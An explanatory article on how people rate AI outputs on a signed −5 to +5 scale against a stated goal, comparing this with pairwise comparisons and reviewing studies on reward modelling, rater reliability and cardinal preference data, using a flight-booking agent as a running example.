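# Rating AI behaviour from −5 to +5 against a stated goal: design choices and reliability

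## What a goal-relative rating is

A goal-relative rating is a score from −5 to +5 that a person gives to one output or action of an AI system after reading the goal it should serve. A score of +5 means the output serves the goal very well, −5 means it works strongly against the goal, and 0 means it does neither. Developers use human judgements like these in place of a formula for good behaviour, because nobody can write one down for most of the tasks people give AI systems. They usually collect the judgements through pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs without scoring either.

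Suppose an AI agent can browse websites and make purchases, and a user gives it the goal "book a refundable flight to Madrid for under $400". Here are four things the agent might do, with a plausible score for each.

| What the agent did | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booked a refundable flight to Madrid for $385 | +5 | Meets every condition |
| Booked a refundable flight to Madrid for $430 | +1 | Over budget, but the user can cancel |
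| Booked nothing | 0 | The user is where they started |
| Bought a non-refundable ticket to Madrid | −4 | Spent money on something the user had ruled out, with no way back |

The $430 booking is hard to rate because the wording of the goal leaves unclear whether $400 is a hard limit. A rater who thinks it is could reasonably give −2, because the agent spent money against an explicit instruction. A rater who thinks the user wouldn't mind the extra $30 could give +3. The 0 for booking nothing also depends on the decision to let zero mean no progress.

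### Three choices that come apart

The scheme combines three design choices. The rater judges one output at a time, the scale includes zero and negative values, and the rater is given a stated goal. Each choice can be made without the others.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) surveys 141 papers and sorts the feedback they describe along nine dimensions. One dimension is whether a judgement concerns a single behaviour or compares one behaviour with another, and another is how many values the person can choose from. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating and a pairwise comparison therefore differ on the first dimension, although both offer two values. None of the nine dimensions covers whether the rater had a goal to read or where a scale puts its zero.

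Researchers have long had people judge AI behaviour against a goal without rating it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an agent that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. For each judgement, a person watched two video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The agent moved at random at the start, so even the better of two early clips was presumably far from a backflip. *PADMÉ* (2026) has annotators compare two agent conversations on a single named criterion, then rate their confidence as 0, 50 or 100. Its instructions warn that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one on the criterion. A criterion is narrower than a goal, but in both studies the rater knows the standard and compares two examples without scoring either example.

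An even more familiar method is to score one output at a time, with no stated goal and no negative scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a 1–5 score for a single completion, the text a language model produces in response to a prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons separate positive from negative ratings but offer nothing in between, and the only goal is whatever the user wanted.

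Comparisons can also have signed scores. Lambert describes a common format that runs from "A much better than B" through "tie" to "B much better than A". If the five options are numbered from +2 to −2, they look like a signed rating, but zero means only that A and B are equally good, whether both are perfect bookings or both are non-refundable tickets. Some early work on language models used eight options and no tie, but the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training.

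Other schemes rate one output at a time against a goal but have no negative numbers. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), raters read a conversation between two agents, each with an assigned social goal such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy film, and score how far each agent got on a scale from 0 to 10. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, scored chatbot advice from 0 to 3 on whether it advanced the user's stated goal, with 0 for a reply that abandons the goal and 3 for substantive help that the user can act on. On scales like these, an agent that does nothing and an agent that does damage both get the lowest score.

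The closest published match to the full scheme comes from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*. Their annotators read a task description and the record of an agent's attempt at it, and label each step the agent took:

- +1 if the step is correct and clearly advances the task
- 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference
- −1 if it is wrong or counterproductive

Opening an airline's page and finding it down through no fault of the agent would be rated 0. Fan and colleagues added the neutral label so that agents would not lose marks for necessary exploration. Their scale reflects all three choices, but it has three values, while the goal-relative rating has eleven.

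### Writing the score down

The score is r(x, y, g), where x is the situation (the user's request, the fares on sale that day), y is the output or action, and g is the goal. The standard notation omits g. Xiao and Zhu (2026) write r(x, y) in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer-reviewed, writes a rating as f(x, y) = s. In that notation, either x includes the goal or the rater has to guess it.

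Writing g separately makes it easy to see that a rating can change sign when only the goal changes and x and y stay fixed. The non-refundable ticket scored −4 against the goal of a refundable flight under $400. If the user had instead asked for "the cheapest flight to Madrid, I am definitely going", and this was the cheapest, the same purchase would deserve +5.

Ariel and Laban's definition depends on whether a response did what the person asked, regardless of whether every user would want that. A list of practical steps succeeds for someone who has lost a job and asks what to do first, but the same kind of list fails for someone who only wants comfort. The benchmark has a separate set of 35 scenarios to catch this failure. Rating a response this way requires a usable goal g. The annotation guidelines of *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, treat "is the task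 goal valid enough to evaluate?" as a separate question from how well the agent did.

The survey also classes ratings as cardinal data, which show how much better one thing is than another, and comparisons as ordinal data, which show only which is better. This extra information makes ratings attractive, but only to the extent that raters use the numbers consistently.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. The policy is the system's rule for choosing outputs or actions. Xiao and Zhu define a language model's policy as the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text. For the booking agent, we can think of the policy as whatever determines which fare it clicks on.

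Training involves too many attempts for people to score them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the situation and the output into a single number. In the full procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy produces outputs, people judge a sample of them, developers fit the reward model to those judgements, and they then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

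When people judge outputs by comparing two at a time, their choices have to be converted into numbers, because training the policy requires a number for each output on its own. Xiao and Zhu note that developers train the reward model on pairs and then use it to score outputs one by one.

### What comparisons leave open

The usual converter is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a positive strength p, and that the chance of a person preferring output 1 to output 2 is p1/(p1 + p2). Write each strength as p = exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by exp(r1). The result is

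P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a reward model by finding the scores that make the choices people made as probable as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace the formula to the matching of players in games. They add that it was unclear why the formula should carry over to language models, where people compare only a small number of the possible pairs.

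Adding the same constant c to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, because the formula contains only their difference, and (r1 + c) − (r2 + c) = r1 − r2. If a reward model gives 5 to the $385 booking and 3 to the refundable one at $430, it predicts that 88% of people will prefer the cheaper ticket. Subtracting 6 from both scores gives −1 and −3. The prediction is still 88%, but both bookings now look harmful. More comparisons would not determine where zero belongs, because every comparison fits the two sets of scores equally well. Comparisons constrain only the distance between scores, since a wider gap predicts a more lopsided vote.

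The constant could even differ between requests without affecting any comparison, because the comparisons that Xiao and Zhu describe always pair two outputs for the same request. A 3 for a flight booking need not mean the same thing as a 3 for a hotel booking. One way to limit this freedom in the scores, which Xiao and Zhu report, is to penalise the reward model when the two scores in a pair have a sum far from zero. This centres each pair around zero, which helps with training, but zero is then roughly the midpoint of the two outputs compared, regardless of whether either got the user to Madrid.

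In goal-relative ratings, the rater sets the zero point. Whether different raters use the same one is an empirical question.

### Reliability and validity

Two raters could agree almost perfectly on the scores for a hundred flight bookings, and agree again a week later, while both ignoring one of the user's two requirements. This would happen if they gave +5 to any ticket to Madrid under $400 and lower scores to more expensive ones, without ever opening the fare conditions.

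Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs and not from raters or chance. These two raters' scores are highly reliable because they respond consistently to a real difference, the price. Validity is whether the scores measure how well an output serves the goal, and these scores have low validity. Scores that are mostly noise can't be valid, but reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing.

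The distinction does not match some existing terminology. Metz and colleagues separate "precision", which includes repeatability and consistency, from "unbiasedness", which includes cognitive bias and differences in how people use a scale. A bias that every rater shares does not affect reliability as defined here, but combining a generous rater with a harsh one lowers it, even if each is perfectly consistent.

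Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 responses and reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 on whether the response advanced the goal. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily.) They put little weight on this figure because two people who wrote a scoring guide together will agree "almost by construction". So they recruited two outsiders, who scored 191 of the responses and reached 0.89 both with each other and with the authors. This is much better evidence that other people can apply the guide, but it doesn't show that the guide captures what the users needed.

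In the same study, two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored all the responses. On this question, the models agreed with each other at 0.80, but with the human average at only 0.71 and 0.68. The agreement between the models therefore overstates how well they match human scores.

### How far the published evidence reaches

Nobody seems to have published a reliability figure for the full scheme, which rates one output at a time against a stated goal, in whole numbers from −5 to +5. The closest figure is from *AgentProcessBench*, which used a three-value version. Two experts independently labelled each of 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them, for a kappa of 0.767.

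That is a good result, but the annotators could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. Fan and colleagues argue that the experts still judged independently, since the final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but two people reading the same hints may still agree more than two people without any. The labelling rules also raise agreement. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error, which settles many cases that raters might otherwise have disputed.

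Other studies of agents found lower agreement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), kappa was 0.57 on whether an agent had met its goal and 0.45 on whether its steps were correct. The difference matters for a scheme meant to cover both outputs and single actions. *SOTOPIA* (2023), which had people rate agents in social role-play, reports a kappa for the goal ratings of 0.50 when the scores are sorted into three bins, 0.40 with four and 0.38 with five. Some drop is to be expected because finer bins give people more ways to differ, but it is risky to assume that agreement measured with three labels would hold with eleven.

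Negative ratings have the least evidence behind them. The 0–3 and 0–10 scales measure degrees of success, so they provide evidence only about the upper half of the range. Comparisons against a stated goal show how outputs rank. *AgentProcessBench* has a single negative label, so a clumsy repeated search and an irreversible purchase both get −1. None of these studies tested whether two people can agree that the non-refundable ticket is a −4 rather than a −2.

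## Deciding whether to rate or to compare

The main advantage of pairwise comparisons is that people can give the same answer even if they use numbers differently. Two people who disagree about whether the non-refundable ticket deserves −4 or −2 will probably agree that it is worse than booking nothing. But a comparison contains less information than two scores, so the choice depends on whether a developer needs the extra information enough to accept noisier answers.

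### What a score adds

Suppose the booking agent attempts the Madrid request twice. In one attempt it buys a non-refundable ticket to Madrid, and in the other it buys one to Málaga. Someone comparing the attempts would pick Madrid, and the developer would record that attempt as a win. If the same person rated each attempt instead, they might give −4 and −5, and the developer would see that both failed.

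Comparisons also lose the size of the gap. The $385 booking beats both the $430 booking and the non-refundable ticket, and each result counts as one win. Scores of +5, +1 and −4 show that the first gap is 4 points and the second is 9.

Scores can also be compared across tasks. If an agent averages +1 on flights and +4 on hotels, the developer knows that flights need more work. Comparisons made only within each task cannot show this. But the averages are only informative if raters mean roughly the same thing by +1 in both tasks.

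### A theorem about ordinal data

Comparisons that don't record how much better one response is can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes on the first prompt, while B does slightly better on the other two. B therefore wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and B's improvements are worth 0.2 each, A is better overall, by 100 to 0.4.

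Their theorem generalises the example. If a training procedure sees only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, it cannot pick the developer's most preferred model for every possible combination of preferences and available models, however many prompts it uses.

Suppose two models differ on only two requests, where the first model books the better flight and the second books the better hotel. One developer prefers the first model overall because they care more about flights, while another prefers the second because they care more about hotels. They agree on which flight and which hotel are better, so they would supply identical comparisons. A procedure that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the model they like less.

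This proves that comparisons can fail, but not that they often do. If one available model gave the best response to every request, comparisons would be enough to find it. The problem arises when improving some responses makes others worse. To see whether this happens in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits people's choices, went down, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. Training made trade-offs between examples, with no data on which mattered more.

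The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two responses from how lopsided the vote is, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that a lopsided vote doesn't always mean a large gap. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model infers the same gap in both cases. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any pair, so there is no vote share to measure. This second point is weaker, because a reward model can pool the votes on many similar pairs.

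The theorem gives less support for a meaningful zero point. Suppose a developer adds 3 to every score for flight requests. Every model answers the same requests, so all their totals rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a separate constant for each prompt never changes which model is best. Choosing the best model therefore requires gaps that are comparable across requests, but not a meaningful zero. A developer needs the zero for other decisions, such as whether even the best model is good enough to release.

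### Putting a price on the difference

To measure the gaps, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better of two chatbot responses instead of the worse one. The labelers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements but never paid the amounts they stated. Some labelers judged each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of using money.

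One labeler assigned a value of 6.34 to getting a full answer to a question about data structures instead of the error text "#NAME?". Another pair contained two accurate explanations of the nuclear family, one slightly more formal and informative, and the difference was valued at 0.13.

These are not ratings of single outputs. The labeler sees both responses, and the price attaches to the difference between them. A price of 6 could separate an excellent answer from a mediocre one, or a mediocre answer from a harmful one. If w is the price of moving from response y to response y′, training looks for scores that make

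(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

as small as possible on average. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, just as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary rating (Likert) scales as a source of cardinal data. They need a gap of 5 to be worth exactly five gaps of 1, and they see no reason to think that points on a 1–5 scale behave this way. The objection also applies to a scale from −5 to +5. Moving one booking from −5 to 0 would have to be worth the same as moving five bookings from +4 to +5, and raters are unlikely to have this in mind when they choose a number.

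The limited range of an eleven-point scale causes a further problem, because fixing the medical error can add at most 10 points. If a rater gives one point for each small improvement in style, eleven such improvements add 11 points and outweigh the medical fix, although in the original example they would be worth 2.2 and the fix 100.

In the first experiment, comparisons were enough in most cases, but prices helped a lot in the rest. Labelers judged toy models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the responses, priced the differences and said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where prices gave an acceptable answer 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either answer was acceptable when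 a labeler was indifferent.)

A second experiment used exact gaps in reward computed by an existing reward model, and training on them produced 50% more reward than training on comparisons. Because these labels contained no human noise, the result shows how much perfect cardinal labels would help.

In their third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model on the human prices. It favoured the response people preferred about as often as a model trained on comparisons did, 51.6% against 51.1%. When they weighted each case by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on prices did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. We would hope for roughly this pattern if training on prices gave more weight to large gaps, but the results are reported without standard errors.

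Labelers estimated that giving prices took them about 6–10% more time per example. It is less clear whether prices from different labelers can be pooled, because each training example came from one labeler and agreement between labelers on a small shared set was about 67%.

### Why a score is hard to give

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that he often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. His judgement depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done.

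For example, a rater who sees only the $430 booking can't tell how close it was to the best available option. If the cheapest refundable fare that day was $425, the agent did almost as well as it could. If a $385 fare was on sale, it missed a much better option. Giving the rater a goal helps because it specifies what the agent should achieve, but not what was achievable. A comparison shows the rater at least one alternative.

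Christiano's other objection is that scores have to be both sensitive and consistent. Suppose the agent finds refundable fares at $385 and $380. If both get +5, training doesn't reward the agent for finding the cheaper one. A more sensitive rater could give +4 and +5, but would then have to apply the same fine distinctions tomorrow. If the rater's scores vary by a point from day to day, the noise is as large as the difference. A rater who sees both fares together only has to pick the cheaper one.

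He thinks comparisons are especially promising early in training, when all the outputs are bad. The early backflip clips might all deserve −5, but those ratings wouldn't show which clip came closest to a backflip. Comparing two clips can show the agent how to improve, although, unlike ratings, it doesn't record that both are bad.

People's comparisons can be circular. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices. To handle this, Christiano treats training as a game in which two players each propose an action and the human picks the winner. If training converges, it ends at a mixture of actions that no alternative reliably beats. He would be satisfied with this for most uses, even if each comparison recorded only the winner.

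Whitfill and Slocum appear to disagree with Christiano because they address a different question. Christiano asks whether the chosen action can be reliably improved on. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a policy that has to do worse on one request to do better on another, and a record of which response won each comparison isn't enough to determine how much worse is acceptable.

Language models acting as judges also make circular choices, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). The paper warns that comparing responses can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style. A judge who has to choose between two correct answers may base the choice on such a difference.

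### What the 2017 experiments tested

The case for comparisons often starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the backflip experiment. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games. In the main experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips lasting one or two seconds. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

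Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores, especially on the robotics tasks. They give no figures, so this is best read as a report from experienced practitioners.

They did test scores against comparisons, but with synthetic labels computed from each task's reward function instead of labels from human raters. One version of the reward model learned from each clip's true total reward, and the other learned from which of two clips had the higher total. There were 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

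Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, even though the scores were perfectly accurate. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the rewards varying widely in size, which made the scores hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither format was consistently better. The experiment shows a problem with training on scores that have a wide range, but it didn't test whether people can give good scores. A scale from −5 to +5 has a fixed range, so it should suffer less from this problem.

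### Measuring the noise

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested human scores directly, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 subjects. They randomly assigned each subject either to enter a number for each item or to pick the item with the higher number in each pair.

Shah and colleagues turned the numbers into rankings to make the results comparable. If someone guessed that one person in a photograph was 35 and the next was 40, that counted as judging the second person to be older. A tie counted as half an error.

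| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
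| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points. The tagline and search tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between subjects. Comparisons were also faster, perhaps partly because each one covers two items, so subjects give fewer answers.

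The result is surprising if we think of a comparison as a score with information removed. Anyone with two scores can work out which is higher, and processing data can't add information to it (the data processing inequality). Asking for scores and ranking them afterwards would therefore seem at least as good as asking for comparisons.

Shah and colleagues explain that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. Someone looking at two circles can see which is larger without estimating either area, while estimating each area separately introduces two errors that can reverse the order. Scores and comparisons come from different mental processes, so the inequality doesn't apply.

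Differences in how generous or harsh raters are can't explain this result alone. Each ranking came from two answers by the same subject, so a habit of guessing ten years too high would raise both answers equally and leave their order unchanged. The remaining cause is inconsistency within one person's answers, which is harder to correct.

Lower noise still has to be weighed against lost information, because a comparison gives only one of two answers. Shah and colleagues model both formats mathematically. Suppose there are d items and n judgements, spread evenly, and the noise in a single score has standard deviation s. With scores, the average squared error per item is

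d × s² / n

For 20 bookings, 200 scores and a noise of 2 points, this is 20 × 4 / 200 = 0.4, or a typical error of about 0.6 points. With comparisons whose noise has standard deviation c, and enough of them, the error lies between

0.0008 × κ × d × c² / n  and  (5 / κ²) × d × c² / n

where κ is at most 1/4 and gets smaller as the items become more spread out relative to the noise. Both formats depend on d and n in the same way, so collecting more data doesn't change which is better. What matters is how noisy comparisons are relative to scores.

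The two limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how low the noise has to be. Shah and colleagues' practical rule is to collect a few ratings and comparisons of items with known answers, estimate the noise in each format, and use comparisons if their noise is low enough.

Shah and colleagues applied both models to three of their tasks, using five subjects per format. For distances between cities, where scores were much noisier, comparisons cut the average squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling, where the error rates were closer, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons ranked the items better in all three tasks. But before measuring the error, they rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to +1, which removed the absolute level, one of the main things a rating is meant to provide.

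Scores can be recovered from comparisons only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. A single comparison between a flight and a hotel would be enough to link those two groups, but the upper bound on the error would then grow with the cube of the number of items, rather than with the square, as it does when the comparisons are well spread.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

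Rating two outputs and comparing them can give different winners. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and also collected comparisons of the same responses. Across 500 pairs, the order implied by the ratings matched the comparison only 40.6% of the time.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 27.5% of pairs the ratings were equal but the comparison had a winner, and in 17.5% the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. In another 14.2%, the two methods gave opposite winners. Some of the tied ratings reflect the lack of sensitivity that worried Christiano, since many responses got a perfect 7 and ratings can't distinguish between two responses that both got a 7.

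Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agree when they all make comparisons. They checked one person's choice against the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons (40.6% full matches plus half of the 45.0% where only one side said "equal"). Ratings thus disagreed with comparisons about as much as people making comparisons disagreed with each other, so much of the mismatch could be ordinary noise.

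Bansal and colleagues think the format also changes what people pay attention to. In one of their examples, the people comparing two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating the responses marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. If this is common, ratings may be the better choice when following the goal matters more than being pleasant to read. A few examples can't show that it is common, though, and Bansal and colleagues found that the pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed were closer in quality.

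The format can also affect the results of an evaluation. When people compared the trained models' responses, the model trained on comparisons improved more, but when they rated the responses, the model trained on ratings was slightly ahead. A developer who tests only in the format used for training may therefore overestimate the benefit.

### Newer studies with human raters

In two recent studies, the same people used both formats, and agreement was higher when they compared than when they rated. In the more detailed study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories. The specialists rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and later compared pairs of the same paintings.

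Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into winners and ties to measure agreement on the same pairs. Kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and on 28.7% when their ratings were converted. The experts could look at reference paintings for the score levels while rating, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the gap.

Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from the order of the work. The experts always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so they already knew the paintings when they began comparing. A five-point scale also produces many ties. Comparisons had their largest advantage on overall quality and artistic conception, the vaguest qualities. If the same is true of AI behaviour, the case for comparisons would be stronger when the goal is vaguer.

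Comparing took about 108 hours of expert time in total here, while rating took about 7. A single comparison is quick, but the 50 paintings in each category form 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts judged 612 of those pairs on every quality. The speed advantage that Shah and colleagues found can disappear when a developer wants a full ranking.

The other study suggests that seeing two outputs together may matter more than choosing between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate translations in three ways. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two was better. Marking errors gives each translation its own score, so the second method combines rating and comparing.

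| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Scoring two translations side by side was the most reliable method in both languages, while choosing a winner was barely more reliable than scoring one translation at a time. Side-by-side scoring also made translators more consistent. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it the same way 67.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing a winner costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it was worse at detecting subtle differences.

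Language models show a similar pattern when they evaluate translations. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), showing models two translations together usually improved the ranking but did not make the models better overall at locating errors.

None of these studies used a signed scale or asked people to judge an agent's actions against a goal. They support using comparisons to rank things of similar quality, but they don't show how well people can tell a harmful action from a merely useless one.

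### Choosing a format

Ratings are the right choice when a decision depends on the level of performance. A developer might want to know whether the booking agent does more good than harm, which of its attempts to discard, or whether it handles flights worse than hotels.

Comparisons are better for picking the best of several outputs for the same request, particularly when the differences are small or every attempt is still poor. They also suit goals that people can recognise but not easily grade, such as a graceful backflip. If the developer needs to know how much each improvement matters, people can put a price on the difference or say how much better one output is, without having to agree on what a score of zero means.

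Collecting both ratings and comparisons makes sense when a developer needs a fine ranking and an absolute level. *DARC* (2026) does this in its human evaluation, with scores from 0 to 10 and separate comparisons. Zhao and colleagues combine the two. They fix the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, then use the comparisons to order the rest. Including the rated paintings reduced the average difference between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.282 to 0.157 points on the five-point scale.

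The same approach could work for goal-relative ratings. Raters would score a small set of outputs on both sides of zero and compare the others. If q is an output's strength according to the comparisons, the conversion would be

score = −5 + 10 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

with a and b chosen to fit the rated outputs. Each type of task would need some rated outputs of its own, unless people also made comparisons across tasks. A cheaper option is to show two outputs together and ask for a score for each, as Song and colleagues did with translations. The risk is that a mediocre booking looks better next to a terrible one, so the developer should vary the pairings and check that the scores hold steady.

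If the choice is still unclear, a pilot can settle it. The developer can prepare a few dozen pairs whose correct order is known, such as the same refundable flight at two prices, both over the budget, then have some people score the bookings separately and others compare them. If the scores get the order wrong about as often as the comparisons do, ratings are the better choice, because they also record how good or bad each booking is. If the scores do much worse, the developer should use comparisons for the ranking and a smaller set of ratings to find where zero falls in it.

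## Stating the goal and what the score is relative to

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide which goal the raters will read and what a score of 0 means. Changing either can turn a positive score negative, even if the agent's behaviour is the same.

### What a stated goal buys

Suppose the booking agent buys a refundable $210 ticket to Madrid that lands at 11 pm on Thursday after a long layover. If the user asked to "get to Madrid this week as cheaply as possible" and the cheapest available fare was $205, the ticket deserves about +4. If the user asked to "get to Madrid in time for a meeting at 3 pm on Thursday", the same ticket deserves about −3, because the user will miss the meeting and now has a ticket to cancel.

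A rater who sees the plane ticket without the goal has to make up a goal. Someone on a tight budget might give +3, and someone who hates layovers might give −2. Asking them to rate more carefully wouldn't make them agree, because they are rating against different goals.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe this problem mathematically. They use the word "context" for anything that settles what the user wants, such as a goal, a criterion or a description of the user. In their model, the ideal score for an output without a stated context is an average over the contexts the user might have had in mind:

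u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) × u(x, z, y)

Here x is the request, y is the output, z is a possible context, and p(z | x) is the probability that someone making request x has context z. A rater who thinks the two Madrid goals are equally likely would give the $210 ticket a score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5. A booking that hardly matters could get the same score, but this one will either delight the user or leave them stuck in an airport during the meeting.

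Pitis and colleagues also prove that the error in judging the gap between two outputs is at most the error that remains when the judge knows the true context, plus the change in the judged gap from assuming the wrong one. Suppose the alternative to the $210 ticket is a $385 direct flight that lands at noon on Thursday, worth +1 for the cheap trip and +5 for the meeting. A rater who wrongly assumes the user wants a cheap trip puts the $210 ticket 3 points ahead, when it should be 8 points behind. Stating the goal removes this 11-point error but doesn't make the rater any better at judging flights.

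To test whether stated contexts work, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which which response is better depends on the context. One item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza and has two responses, one about nutrition and history and the other about the pizza business. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student entering a business competition should prefer the second. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time when the context was a short criterion and 95% when it described the user's situation.

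Pitis and colleagues cite annotator agreement of about 65% for ordinary comparisons without added context. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items and the researchers designed them to be easy once the context was known. The result shows that a stated goal can reverse people's judgements when one output plainly fits it better, but it doesn't show how much a goal helps when the choice is close.

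### Training with a stated standard

A stated standard can also help the reward model. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read a request, a response and a principle such as "clarity", and predict whether the response satisfies the principle. The model judges one response at a time, as in a goal-relative rating, but the paper uses yes or no instead of a scale because people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. A principle is also narrower than a goal, because a clear answer can still be useless.

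The people who commented on the responses never saw these principles, which a language model extracted from their comments afterwards. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if all three people commenting on a response had raised something similar, which cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000. The study therefore tests training on a stated standard rather than rating against one.

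They compared several reward models on two benchmarks that test whether a model can identify the better response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons, no principle | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

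On JudgeBench, training on many principles gave no advantage over training on one until the researchers also gave the model a suitable principle for each kind of test, which the comparison-trained model didn't have. Goal-relative ratings are meant to use this kind of information, since the developer has the goal and can supply it.

Wang and colleagues then used a principle-based reward model to train a language model. The language model's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of chatbot responses, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. With the comparison-trained reward model, it reached 47.5. The principle-based reward model also reasoned in writing before each judgement, while the comparison-trained one did not, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

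Approval can mean different things when nobody states the standard. Wang and colleagues note that the most upvoted comment on some online forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A model trained on upvotes from both would learn from an unknown mixture of humour and accuracy.

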